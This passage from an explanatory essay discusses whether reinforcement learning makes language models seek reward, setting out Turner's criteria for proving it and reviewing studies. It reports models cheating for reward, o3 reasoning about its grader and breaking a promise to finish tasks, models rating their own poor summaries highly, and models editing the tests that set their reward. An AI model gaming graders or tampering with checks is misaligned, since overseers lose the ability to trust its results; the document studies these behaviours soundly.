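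The questions covered topics such as deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, but did not measure reward-seeking on its own. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat for reward on their training tasks could start to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers first gave a model documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad, the wider misbehavior disappeared. The effect of learning to cheat therefore depended partly on what the model had read about the kind of AI that cheats.

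The old picture of the reward-seeking machine could become partly self-fulfilling. Suppose a language model sometimes reasons about its grader because it was trained on texts saying that AI systems want reward. If this reasoning helps it score well, training will strengthen it. Those texts may therefore have made their prediction more accurate for models trained on them, even if it was wrong about machines in general.

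Pretraining text about reward-seeking AI is only part of the explanation, because training strengthens thinking about the grader only if it increases reward. In o3's case it probably often did, and a model might discover this without having read any stories about such AI. Separating the two explanations would require pretraining models with and without text about reward-seeking AI, giving them the same reinforcement learning, and measuring how closely they follow their graders. Tice and colleagues have done the pretraining step with text about AI in general, and Højmark and colleagues have a method for the measurement.

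### Turner's test

Turner has said what result would prove him wrong. A published study would have to show a system that, given a clear choice between getting more reward and doing the task, chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by changing the reward code or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete a task wouldn't count.

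The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time, which is above 70 percent, but it did so to finish the task, so it wasn't choosing reward over the task. It also didn't interfere with the signal. The test with odd and even numbers comes much closer to offering the right choice, and the late version's tendency to follow the hint did come from ordinary training. But typing an odd number is an attempt to satisfy a grader rather than interfere with it.

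Africa and Ting's models did control their signal, and gave themselves nearly full marks for poor summaries. But they never had to choose between a high grade and a good summary, and their training directly rewarded high grades. Redwood's models edited the tests that determined their reward, which is closer to what Turner has in mind. However, their training also rewarded the editing, and the experiments on their beliefs did not offer them the alternative of a working program with no reward.

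None of these results meets Turner's conditions, but they show that ordinary training can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences, which is a good part of what people feared from reward-seeking agents. A model could do whatever its grader seems to prefer, against the wishes of its users and developers, and still never meet Turner's conditions because it never gets a chance to tamper with the reward signal. Turner made a second, stricter prediction to account for the effect of training on text about AI. Even if some system meets the first conditions, he expects the result won't hold up in a model trained on no such text, or once researchers have removed the stereotype of the badly behaved machine.
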